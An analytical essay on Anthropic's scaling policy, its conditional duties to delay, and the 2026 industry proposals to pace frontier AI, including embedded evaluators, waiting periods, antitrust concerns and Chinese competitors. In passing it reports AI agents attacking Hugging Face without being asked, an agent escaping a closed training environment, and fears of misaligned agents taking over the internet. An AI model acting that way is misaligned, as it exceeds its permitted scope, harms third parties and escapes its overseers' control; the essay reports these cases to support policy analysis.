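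Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February. In version 3.0, it asked only whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, in version 3.1, it added the cost test and explained that doubling referred to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. It compared that rate with the progress it would have expected without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds a second comparison, with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

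The change makes the threshold harder to cross. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at the old ninefold. Ninefold is double the expected rate, since 3 × 3 = 9, so it would have satisfied the comparison in version 3.1. It does not satisfy the one in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, and that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. GovAI had already called the bar in version 3.0 "very high".

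A high bar keeps many careless developers out of the reference class. If Dogwood's model can help design biological weapons but cannot automate AI research, Dogwood could count under OpenAI's clause but not under Appendix A's matching clause, so it could not stop Appendix A's clause from binding. But Anthropic's own models must meet the same bar before the company has to delay. If Anthropic built a model that could help experts develop new biological weapons but could not automate AI research, Appendix A would not require it to wait, even if every competitor were far more careful.

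The definition is also hard to apply to other developers. Anthropic wrote the cost test about its own models and staff, and does not explain whether a rival's model would have to replace the rival's researchers or Anthropic's, who may be more numerous and do different work. The doubling test refers to AI progress as a whole, so it doesn't identify the developer responsible. Anthropic has had difficulty judging even its own models. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an older, lower threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but found the assessment more subjective than it would have liked. It would know much less about a competitor's unreleased model.

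### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Each scenario in Appendix A combines a group of rivals, a standard of evidence and a duty.

| Scenario | Rivals that count | Evidence Anthropic needs | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Every competitor | "Clear evidence" that none will soon have a highly capable model | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it does or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
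| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will | "Strong evidence" that all of them can make such an argument | Meet or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | Any single competitor | "Strong evidence" of a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

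In the lead scenario, Anthropic considers only its competitors' capabilities, not their safeguards. The duty to delay is harder to trigger than to end, because Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, but can stop once it no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic does not put numbers on "soon" or "significant". If it expected to finish its safety work in six months and a rival was eight months behind, it might or might not have to delay. Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail the American leaders therefore affect whether the duty applies.

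The lead scenario also gives Anthropic a reason to delay calling its own model highly capable. GovAI describes the same problem in the old policy. Crossing a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The new policy removes much of that incentive, but some of it returns when Anthropic is the only leader and a declaration would oblige it to wait.

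The second scenario is a matching clause of the "all rivals" type. Competitors must be *able* to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, so in principle a secretive developer could qualify without publishing anything. In practice, Anthropic would need to see a good deal of evidence. Anthropic warns in the introduction to the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to use its judgment. It hopes developers will invest in safety demonstrations that others can check, as it intends to do.

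Anthropic's commitment applies only if all its relevant competitors are careful, but it is unclear how much it requires when some are more careful than others. Anthropic must "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". If Oak made the same commitment and its rivals Alder, Birch and Cedar had safeguards that scored 9, 8 and 7, Oak might have to reach 9 to match all three, or it might argue that 7 puts it in line with the group. The first reading fits the word "exceed" better, because a developer that scores 7 is behind two of the three.

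The upleveling scenario is a best-practice clause, and it can apply today because it doesn't require either company to have a highly capable model. GovAI considers it a valuable addition that supports a "race to the top" and would like other companies to adopt it. However, under the cost condition, Anthropic doesn't have to match Google's protection if Google can provide it cheaply with infrastructure it already owns and Anthropic would have to spend much more.

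None of the three scenarios mentions nationality, so a Chinese developer with a highly capable model would count under Appendix A like any other. By contrast, the pacing plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward in 2026 begins with companies in democracies. The word "competitor" fits a company better than a military laboratory that sells nothing, although states were the main concern in the 2023 policy. Anthropic would probably still count a state project, because the appendix also refers to "other relevant AI developers" and Anthropic's reasons for the clauses would apply to a state project too.

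### A careless competitor removes both duties to delay

Appendix A requires a delay if nobody else is close to having a highly capable model, or if everyone who is close is demonstrably careful. If one rival is both capable and careless, neither condition is met. Suppose Oak has adopted the appendix as its policy and has a highly capable model with unfinished safeguards.

| Competitors with a highly capable model, now or soon | Must Oak delay? |
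|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument or loses its significant lead |
| None, but the evidence is unclear | No |
| Alder and Birch, on strong evidence that both are careful | Yes, until it matches them |
| Alder and Birch, both careful, but the evidence is weak | No |
| Alder, Birch and Dogwood, on strong evidence that only Dogwood is careless | No |

The last row is the most important. Oak may have two careful competitors and still not be required to delay because of a third. Dogwood can also end a delay that has already begun. If Oak is alone at the front in January and Dogwood catches up in June, Oak no longer has a significant lead and may go ahead before finishing its safety argument. Even a careful newcomer could temporarily have this effect, because Oak might lose its lead months before it had strong evidence of the newcomer's safeguards.

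Anthropic left this gap deliberately, writing Appendix A for situations in which it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues, in part, that if it paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is more convincing if Anthropic's safety research spreads to other companies, and less so if keeping up with competitors uses most of the time and money that the research needs.

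Karnofsky also describes a gray zone in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable work, including a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in that zone, and thinks that a company pausing alone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. He can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause to warn others would be the best option, but does not want the policy to require one.

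This is a good argument against an automatic pause at the first sign of doubt. It has less force in the lead and matching scenarios, where Anthropic accepts that it should wait until it has a strong argument for safety or has matched its rivals, even without proof of danger. Dogwood's existence affects the downside of waiting but not the evidence about Oak's own model, so the case for the gap rests mainly on competition.

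Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has gone further than the old footnote allowed, which required another developer to have passed a dangerous threshold or be about to. He argues that Anthropic is now willing to pass it first, even if the risk it adds is large. He expects "someone else is worse" to become an almost universal excuse for going ahead. Appendix A partly addresses his objection, because Anthropic may not proceed without a strong safety argument while it has a clear lead at the highly capable level. But he is right about narrow leads. If Dogwood is only a little behind, Oak can release the more dangerous model first and owes no delay, because Dogwood is so close.

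GovAI is less worried about the lost promise to pause, partly because it never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it. It prefers the open rewrite to two alternatives. Anthropic could have left the promise in place and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have left the promise in place and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. But GovAI concedes that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that could have pushed others to act, and that a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release will not get the same reaction.

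### The sentence about pausing in other cases

Version 3.0 had no wording on what Anthropic might do outside the three scenarios. In version 3.1, effective April 2, 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases. Anthropic explained on its policy page that readers had asked for clearer language and that it had already been free to pause under version 3.0.

By Anthropic's own account, the sentence did not change the substance of the policy. A promise to strongly consider a pause is also very hard to break, because Anthropic could discuss one briefly, decide against it and still comply. The sentence has no trigger or standard of evidence, and Anthropic does not have to record that the discussion took place.

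It may still do some good inside the company. Without it, an executive could have argued that the three scenarios were a complete list and that a pause in any other case went against the policy. Now an employee who wants to pause can point to the text. The gain is modest and depends on the people in charge already being inclined to listen.

Mowshowitz published his criticism on April 1, the day before the new version took effect, but the added sentence would probably not have changed his mind. He regards the policy as a set of intentions, which people can trust or not depending on what they think of Anthropic's leaders. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period and the pause significantly hurt it. Such a pause would be a better test than the wording, and if it happened while a careless rival was close behind, it would show that Anthropic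 meant the added sentence.

### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

If Anthropic goes ahead in the gap, it will probably argue that its own model adds little to a danger that others have already created. The policy has a procedure for this argument. It is part of the Risk Reports, assessments of the dangers of its models that the company promises to publish every three to six months. Anthropic must add four things to a report if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies its decision partly by marginal risk:

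- a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with those of "relevant competitors"
- an explanation of how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or developing better ones
- the steps it has taken to warn the public and encourage regulation

"Relevant" competitors don't have to be highly capable, so this comparison can include developers that Appendix A's matching clause leaves out. The last item carries over the lobbying duty from the 2024 footnote. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share of the total risk is small. If Oak raised the yearly chance of disaster from 5 percent to 5.2, it would have to acknowledge that 5.2 percent was high as well as report the increase.

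Relying on marginal risk can also change who must approve a Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must also explicitly approve it. Anthropic decides whether the role was major. GovAI's summary describes the additional approval as required for any decision that rests partly on marginal risk, but under the policy partial reliance triggers only the extra analysis.

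This is more demanding than OpenAI's procedure, which does not require the board's approval. How much it adds depends on the independence of the people who approve the report. Mowshowitz sees little reason for much confidence in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, given its membership and Anthropic's record. The timing could also be a weakness, because the approval applies to a Risk Report. Anthropic does not specify that the board and the trust must give their approval before it releases a model between reports.

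Anthropic must use at least one outside reviewer when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. GovAI observes that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework" on other reports.

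The policy does not require a Risk Report to say which of the three scenarios applies. Anthropic has to discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds set out in its recommendations for the industry, so readers should learn whether it considers its own models highly capable. Unless it relies on marginal risk, it does not have to reveal whether it thinks a competitor is close behind or whether it considers highly capable competitors careful. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether Anthropic is obliged to delay. Adding a line to each report that names the scenario and the evidence for it would fix this with little effort.

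### Security against the strongest outsider

In its security recommendations, Anthropic treats rivals as possible thieves. For models that automate AI research, it recommends that developers protect the weights against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. Anthropic expects this to require roughly Level 4 protection on the research organization RAND's security scale. GovAI describes that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

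The security target is the strength of the strongest plausible attacker outside the regime. If three outsiders have strengths of 9, 6 and 4, developers must be able to withstand an attack of strength 9. If the strongest joins the regime, the target falls to 6. A new outsider can raise the target but never lower it, whereas a new careless competitor can only remove a duty to delay.

This target is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, not an unconditional promise. It becomes part of a duty to delay mainly through Appendix A, when Anthropic is clearly in the lead or its capable competitors are all careful. Suppose Dogwood works for a state with excellent hackers and is careless with its own highly capable model. Dogwood raises the level of security that Anthropic recommends because it is a potential thief, but its carelessness as a competitor also relieves Anthropic of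 the duty to wait until Anthropic has reached that level.

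## The 2026 pacing proposals: democratic companies first

Under Anthropic's three scenarios, the company watches its rivals and works out alone what it owes. During 2026, people at Anthropic and several of those rivals began asking for an arrangement that would slow all of them together. They called it pacing, meaning deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The group expected to slow down changed when executives took up the idea. In July, employees asked for an international effort. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordination among companies in democracies as a step before any global agreement, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

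### The July statement

The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in late July. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

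The signatories wanted the effort to be international because, they wrote, countries as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down alone. A deal among American companies would ease the pressure between those companies but not between countries. The signatories did not all agree on where to begin. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more domestic openness about training and internal use of models, then build verifiable international coordination. Another view in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions is that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

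The number of signatures varied by company. In a July 28 tally that Mowshowitz reprints, 546 people had signed at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind. That was roughly 10, 3 and 2 percent of their staff, based on LinkedIn employee counts. A substantial number of people at Meta also signed, including its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot, was conspicuously absent.

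OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wanted the U.S. government to lead, and hoped to contribute alongside "other labs and the open-source community". That group would include people who publish open-weight models, making it wider than the one Amodei proposed for coordination two months later.

An employee's signature doesn't bind the employer, and nobody promised in July to slow down if others did. Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed because the request was only for the option to slow down, which people can support without thinking it is time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft for the danger. But the signatures are good evidence that many people inside the leading companies saw the race as a coordination problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI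 wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. His colleague Geoff Penington expected coordinating a slowdown to raise antitrust issues, which it did seven weeks later.

### Three steps, each with its own group

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going beyond the July request. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

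Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety work. He also wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He thought OpenAI's failure should lead all of them to do more, whereas under a release clause a rival's failure can be a reason to do less.

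His plan has three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier AI company | Nothing, in Anthropic's case. Amodei asks governments to require it of the others |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier AI companies in democratic countries | Agreement among the companies, and government support for the legally difficult parts |
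| Global coordination | The United States and other democratic governments, together with authoritarian ones | How far authoritarian governments will cooperate, and whether anyone can verify that they comply |

In the first step, a company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its competitors did.

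Embedded evaluators could make the other two steps easier, and help with clauses such as Anthropic's Appendix A, by easing the shortage of evidence about rivals. In the earlier example, Oak had convincing evidence about all three careful rivals only 51 percent of the time. If evaluators raised the chance of convincing evidence about each rival from 80 to 95 percent, the chance for all three would rise to about 86 percent. But this works only if the evaluators are allowed to tell Oak what they find at Alder.

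The second step covers common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei chooses the participants by country. He argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. The first claim is sound if the companies that slow down are the ones competing for the same customers. The second depends on how far behind those outside the agreement are and whether they can be kept there, which is part of the dispute over whether China must be included.

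Under the country test, Anthropic has two different sets of relevant rivals at once. If DeepSeek had a highly capable model and was careless about safety, that could free Anthropic from a duty to delay under Appendix A. It could not release Anthropic from a pledge among democratic companies, because that pledge never depended on DeepSeek's conduct. The pledge would still be harder to keep if DeepSeek caught up, since its members would be losing ground to a company that had made no such commitment.

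The parties to the third step are governments. In September, Amodei wrote of coordinating with authoritarian governments in general "to the extent this is possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the step as coordination between the United States and China on AI safety, combined with continued export controls. He welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

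### What the other leaders agreed to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea with his staff before the essay appeared. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a company meeting where Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival developers, though agreement might be hard to reach.

In a short public reply on September 12, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He called employee-like access for independent evaluators a great idea and promised, without conditions, that OpenAI would do the same. So within a day, a second company had committed to the first step.

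Amodei would probably call this an example of the "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety by staying at the front makes the others race faster, and that its example would still have some effect from second place, which Amodei concedes.

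Altman and Amodei differed on the government's role in coordination. Amodei wanted the U.S. government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. According to 李's Chinese news report *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, Altman repeated this two days later. He said the leading developers should set up a standards body and explore independent audits even without the government, but that global coordination would need government involvement.

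Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before starting a major round of reinforcement learning that it expects to raise capabilities significantly. He hoped other frontier developers would do something similar. 李 reports, citing The Information, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already holding talks about a standards body. Altman used "pacing" to mean that companies should not go as fast as the technology allows, but he did not commit OpenAI to any particular speed in these statements.

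Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, answered Amodei on the same day as Altman. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that both responded in agreement, but does not attribute a specific promise or condition to either. Someone can agree that AI should slow down without accepting on-site evaluators, limits on progress, or talks with China, so this report gives little basis for treating SpaceXAI or Google DeepMind as committed to any of the three steps.

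The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that includes board oversight. Amodei later wrote that it recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. If so, the accord helps mainly with the first step.

### The developers outside the circle

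Amodei's second step applies to "frontier AI companies within democratic countries", without listing them. The four companies whose leaders spoke up on September 12 are a smaller group. Meta, whose chief scientist signed in July, is the obvious omission, and it would fit the description if its models are close enough to the best. Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist also signed, might qualify later. So might Mistral, which is based in France but is less clearly a frontier company.

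The second step excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, however careful they are. This is a drawback of choosing members by country, because a careless company in a democracy would be invited to help set the standards while a careful company elsewhere would have to wait for its government. The rule makes more sense if the main worry is enforcement, because democratic governments can inspect and punish the companies based in their countries, and companies in the same country can more easily take each other to court.

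The circle also leaves out developers that are not companies, such as government laboratories and volunteer groups that improve open-weight models. OpenAI's July wording about the open-source community would have included the volunteer groups.

New York legislators made the broadest proposal. In a letter, they called for a pacing framework among all frontier laboratories, which would base membership on capability regardless of country. If "all" describes the membership they hope for eventually, the framework could start with a few companies and grow. If every laboratory has to join before any slows down, a single refusal would be enough to stop it, and New York has no power over a laboratory that does no business there.

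### What Anthropic now does alone

By November 30, when Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and was ready to slow some of its own work. It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic did this to address safety and security concerns, and that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to any incident.

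*刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models pursue what people intend. It would wait longer if that work fell short in January. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also begun to check major new algorithms for their effect on alignment, and on people's ability to monitor a model, before using them in training.

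*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". He says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. If Oak is three months ahead of Alder, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. Anthropic's delay ends when the company is satisfied with its own work, and Amodei did not make it depend on what OpenAI or Google does. It is therefore less like either duty to delay in Appendix A than like the pause Anthropic promises in its policy to "strongly consider" in other cases.

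Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. This is a first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow over time. The wait applies to capabilities research, so Anthropic could apparently use the new model for safety work immediately.

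Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, as Parekh points out in *AI* (2026). If training took no time, a model could help build its successor 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, about 6 times with a 60-day wait, and only 4 times with a 90-day wait. Because training does take time, adding 14 days will seldom cause a long delay, but a wait of 60 or 90 days could become the main limit on the pace of development.

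Anthropic observes the short waiting period on its own, but the longer one depends on a law that would also apply to its rivals. The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in American legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier more generally. 凤凰网 reports that regulators could also stop the training of a frontier model.

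A law would change which rivals count, because SpaceXAI and Meta would have to comply whether or not their leaders agreed with Amodei. No company would need to judge for itself whether the others were keeping their word. Foreign developers, however, would have to comply only to the extent that American law could reach them. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

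### OpenAI's reply

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. They added, "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

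They proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that the limits should be shared because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind.

The reference class in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is every frontier developer, regardless of country. The essay does consider AI from a national perspective, alongside commercial and human ones, and acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 21, OpenAI had called for global standards with the United States in the lead. Amodei starts with the democracies and works outward, whereas OpenAI starts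 with rules for everyone and gives the United States a special role in writing them.

The sentence about never building superintelligence is unconditional, so it fits awkwardly with OpenAI's release clause. If OpenAI would sooner give up superintelligence than lose control of it, another company's recklessness should not make OpenAI more willing to risk losing control, though the clause could still apply to misuse.

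OpenAI also slowed down on its own in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of its agents escaped from a closed training environment. It wrote that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did not make the pause, the safety cases or the promised evaluators conditional on other companies doing the same. The shared limits do depend on other companies, and Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

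They preferred to measure it by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed using perplexity eight days earlier, as part of a plan for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they had better ways to monitor AI. Such a limit defines rivals by capability, so anyone's model could in principle be tested against it.

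Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, found a problem with comparing companies this way. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose Alder and Birch have equally good models, and each scores a total prediction error of 100 on the same passage. If Alder's model splits the passage into 130 tokens and Birch's into 180, the average error per token is 0.77 for Alder and 0.56 for Birch. Only Birch would already have passed a common limit of 0.70. The companies could fix this by measuring error per character, and Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. But competitors would have a lot of money at stake in such details.

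### Free to slow down already

David Sacks, a technology investor who has served as a White House AI adviser, objected that the companies are already free to slow down. He is right on that narrow point. No law forces Anthropic to start training in November, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work in the autumn of 2026 without anyone's permission. Altman took a similar view of the standards when he declined to wait for an exemption. Slowing down alone may also hurt the companies less than they fear. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced the delay, though one morning of trading is weak evidence of how much a longer delay would hurt.

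The reply to Sacks is that one company's restraint has a limited effect, as in Gan's model. The autumn's voluntary measures are consistent with this, since they lasted weeks and Anthropic chose a waiting period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants for everybody. Sacks's point is a good reason to expect more from each company now, but it is a weak argument against a common rule.

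Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, objects to relying on the companies to regulate themselves. His objection applies most strongly to the September talks and to OpenAI's shared limits, which so far have no outside enforcer. It also applies to embedded evaluators if a company can choose its own evaluators and end the arrangement when it likes.

Amodei's second essay partly answers the objection, because he asks for legislation and wants states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he also argues that companies that comply with AI rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Until Congress acts, though, there is only self-regulation, which the companies can abandon.

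### The antitrust suit

On September 18, six days after the first essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They argue that the four companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which lowers the value of their subscriptions.

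The plaintiffs' main evidence is the public exchange of September 12, when Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of three competitors said the same day that they agreed. American antitrust law generally lets a company develop its products as slowly as it likes, but it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the four companies reached an agreement, not just that they shared an opinion. The replies were vague, which makes them a weak safety commitment but should help the companies on this point.

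The suit is awkward for reciprocal commitments in general. If Oak announces a six-week delay, it is making a decision about its own business. But if it announces that it will delay if Alder, Birch and Cedar do too, and all three agree, a lawyer can describe the exchange as an offer and three acceptances. Clearly stating the rivals and the condition makes a safety pledge easier to check, but also easier to present as a cartel. A published policy such as Anthropic's Appendix A is probably less exposed, because it applies without any competitor having to accept anything.

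Amodei's three steps carry different amounts of this risk. Anthropic can bring in evaluators without consulting anyone. Common safety standards are a familiar kind of cooperation between competitors, although courts can still object to them. Limits on the rate of progress carry the most risk because they directly restrict what the companies offer their customers. Amodei requested a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", which might not cover an agreement to slow down.

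According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to "private self-serving agreements" controlling AI safety. His objection is close to Karpf's complaint about self-regulation. A law of the kind Amodei proposed in November would answer both objections, because the companies would be obeying a statute and would not need promises from one another.

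The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December 2026, though press coverage since September has been sparse. Until it rules, company lawyers have a reason to limit any talks to standards and audits and avoid discussing the speed of development.

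## Chinese developers: when a follower has to be counted

A pledge among Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google would leave DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers free to continue at full speed. The American companies could ignore the Chinese developers, refuse to slow down until they join, or slow down alone and speed up again if one of them gets close. The right choice depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are, how long the American companies intend to slow down, and whether that would slow Chinese work too.

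### The case for counting them

Amodei treats China as the toughest dilemma for his plan, which starts with companies in democracies. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". He therefore wants to keep American export controls on advanced chips and take stronger measures against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The White House has also warned about losing the lead, and opponents of pacing call a slowdown a gift to China.

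The argument is that Chinese developers are close behind, that an American pledge would not bind them, and that they would gain every month the Americans gave up. It also holds that if the Chinese then took the lead, the result would be worse than the danger the pledge was meant to reduce.

The last step has the least support. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

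Another reason to count Chinese developers, apart from national power, is that if a careless developer in Hangzhou loses control of a model, people in California may suffer as much as if OpenAI did. A pledge that keeps four American companies from building a dangerous system achieves less if a fifth company elsewhere builds it a few months later.

### The lead-time test

Suppose a follower lags the leader by L months in reaching a capability, and the leader delays for D months. The follower has to be counted if L < D, because it could reach the capability before the delay ends. If L > D, the leader is still ahead when the delay ends.

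Current estimates put the leading Chinese laboratories six to nine months behind their American counterparts. Dan Wang gives this range in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may grow to as much as nine months. Parekh (2026), in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, puts it at nine months, up from an earlier three to six.

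Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is an example of a short delay, six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a longer delay, achieved by moving computing power from research on new capabilities to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

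| Follower's lag | Six-week delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Follower arrives about 1.6 months after it ends | Follower arrives 9 months before it ends |
| 6 months | About 4.6 months after | 6 months before |
| 9 months | About 7.6 months after | 3 months before |

No Chinese developer has to be counted for the six-week delay, even at the old three-month lag, but all of them have to be counted for the 12-month delay. So someone can reasonably dismiss China as an excuse for refusing a short pause and still think that a year-long pause has to account for China.

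Short delays also add up. Five six-week delays come to almost seven months, more than the lower estimate of the lag. Amodei wants a 60- to 90-day waiting period in law, and a 90-day wait for each of three generations of models could delay releases by nearly nine months in total. A developer that applied the test to each delay separately could pass every time and still lose its lead, unless the lead grew back between delays.

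A delay that fails the test can still be useful. Suppose Oak could build a dangerous system today but waits 12 months, while Dogwood is nine months behind. The delay gains nine months in which nobody has the system. In general, the time gained is the smaller of L and D. Once Dogwood has its system, Oak's last three months of waiting only prevent a second one. It would make sense for Oak to start waiting now and reconsider when Dogwood gets close.

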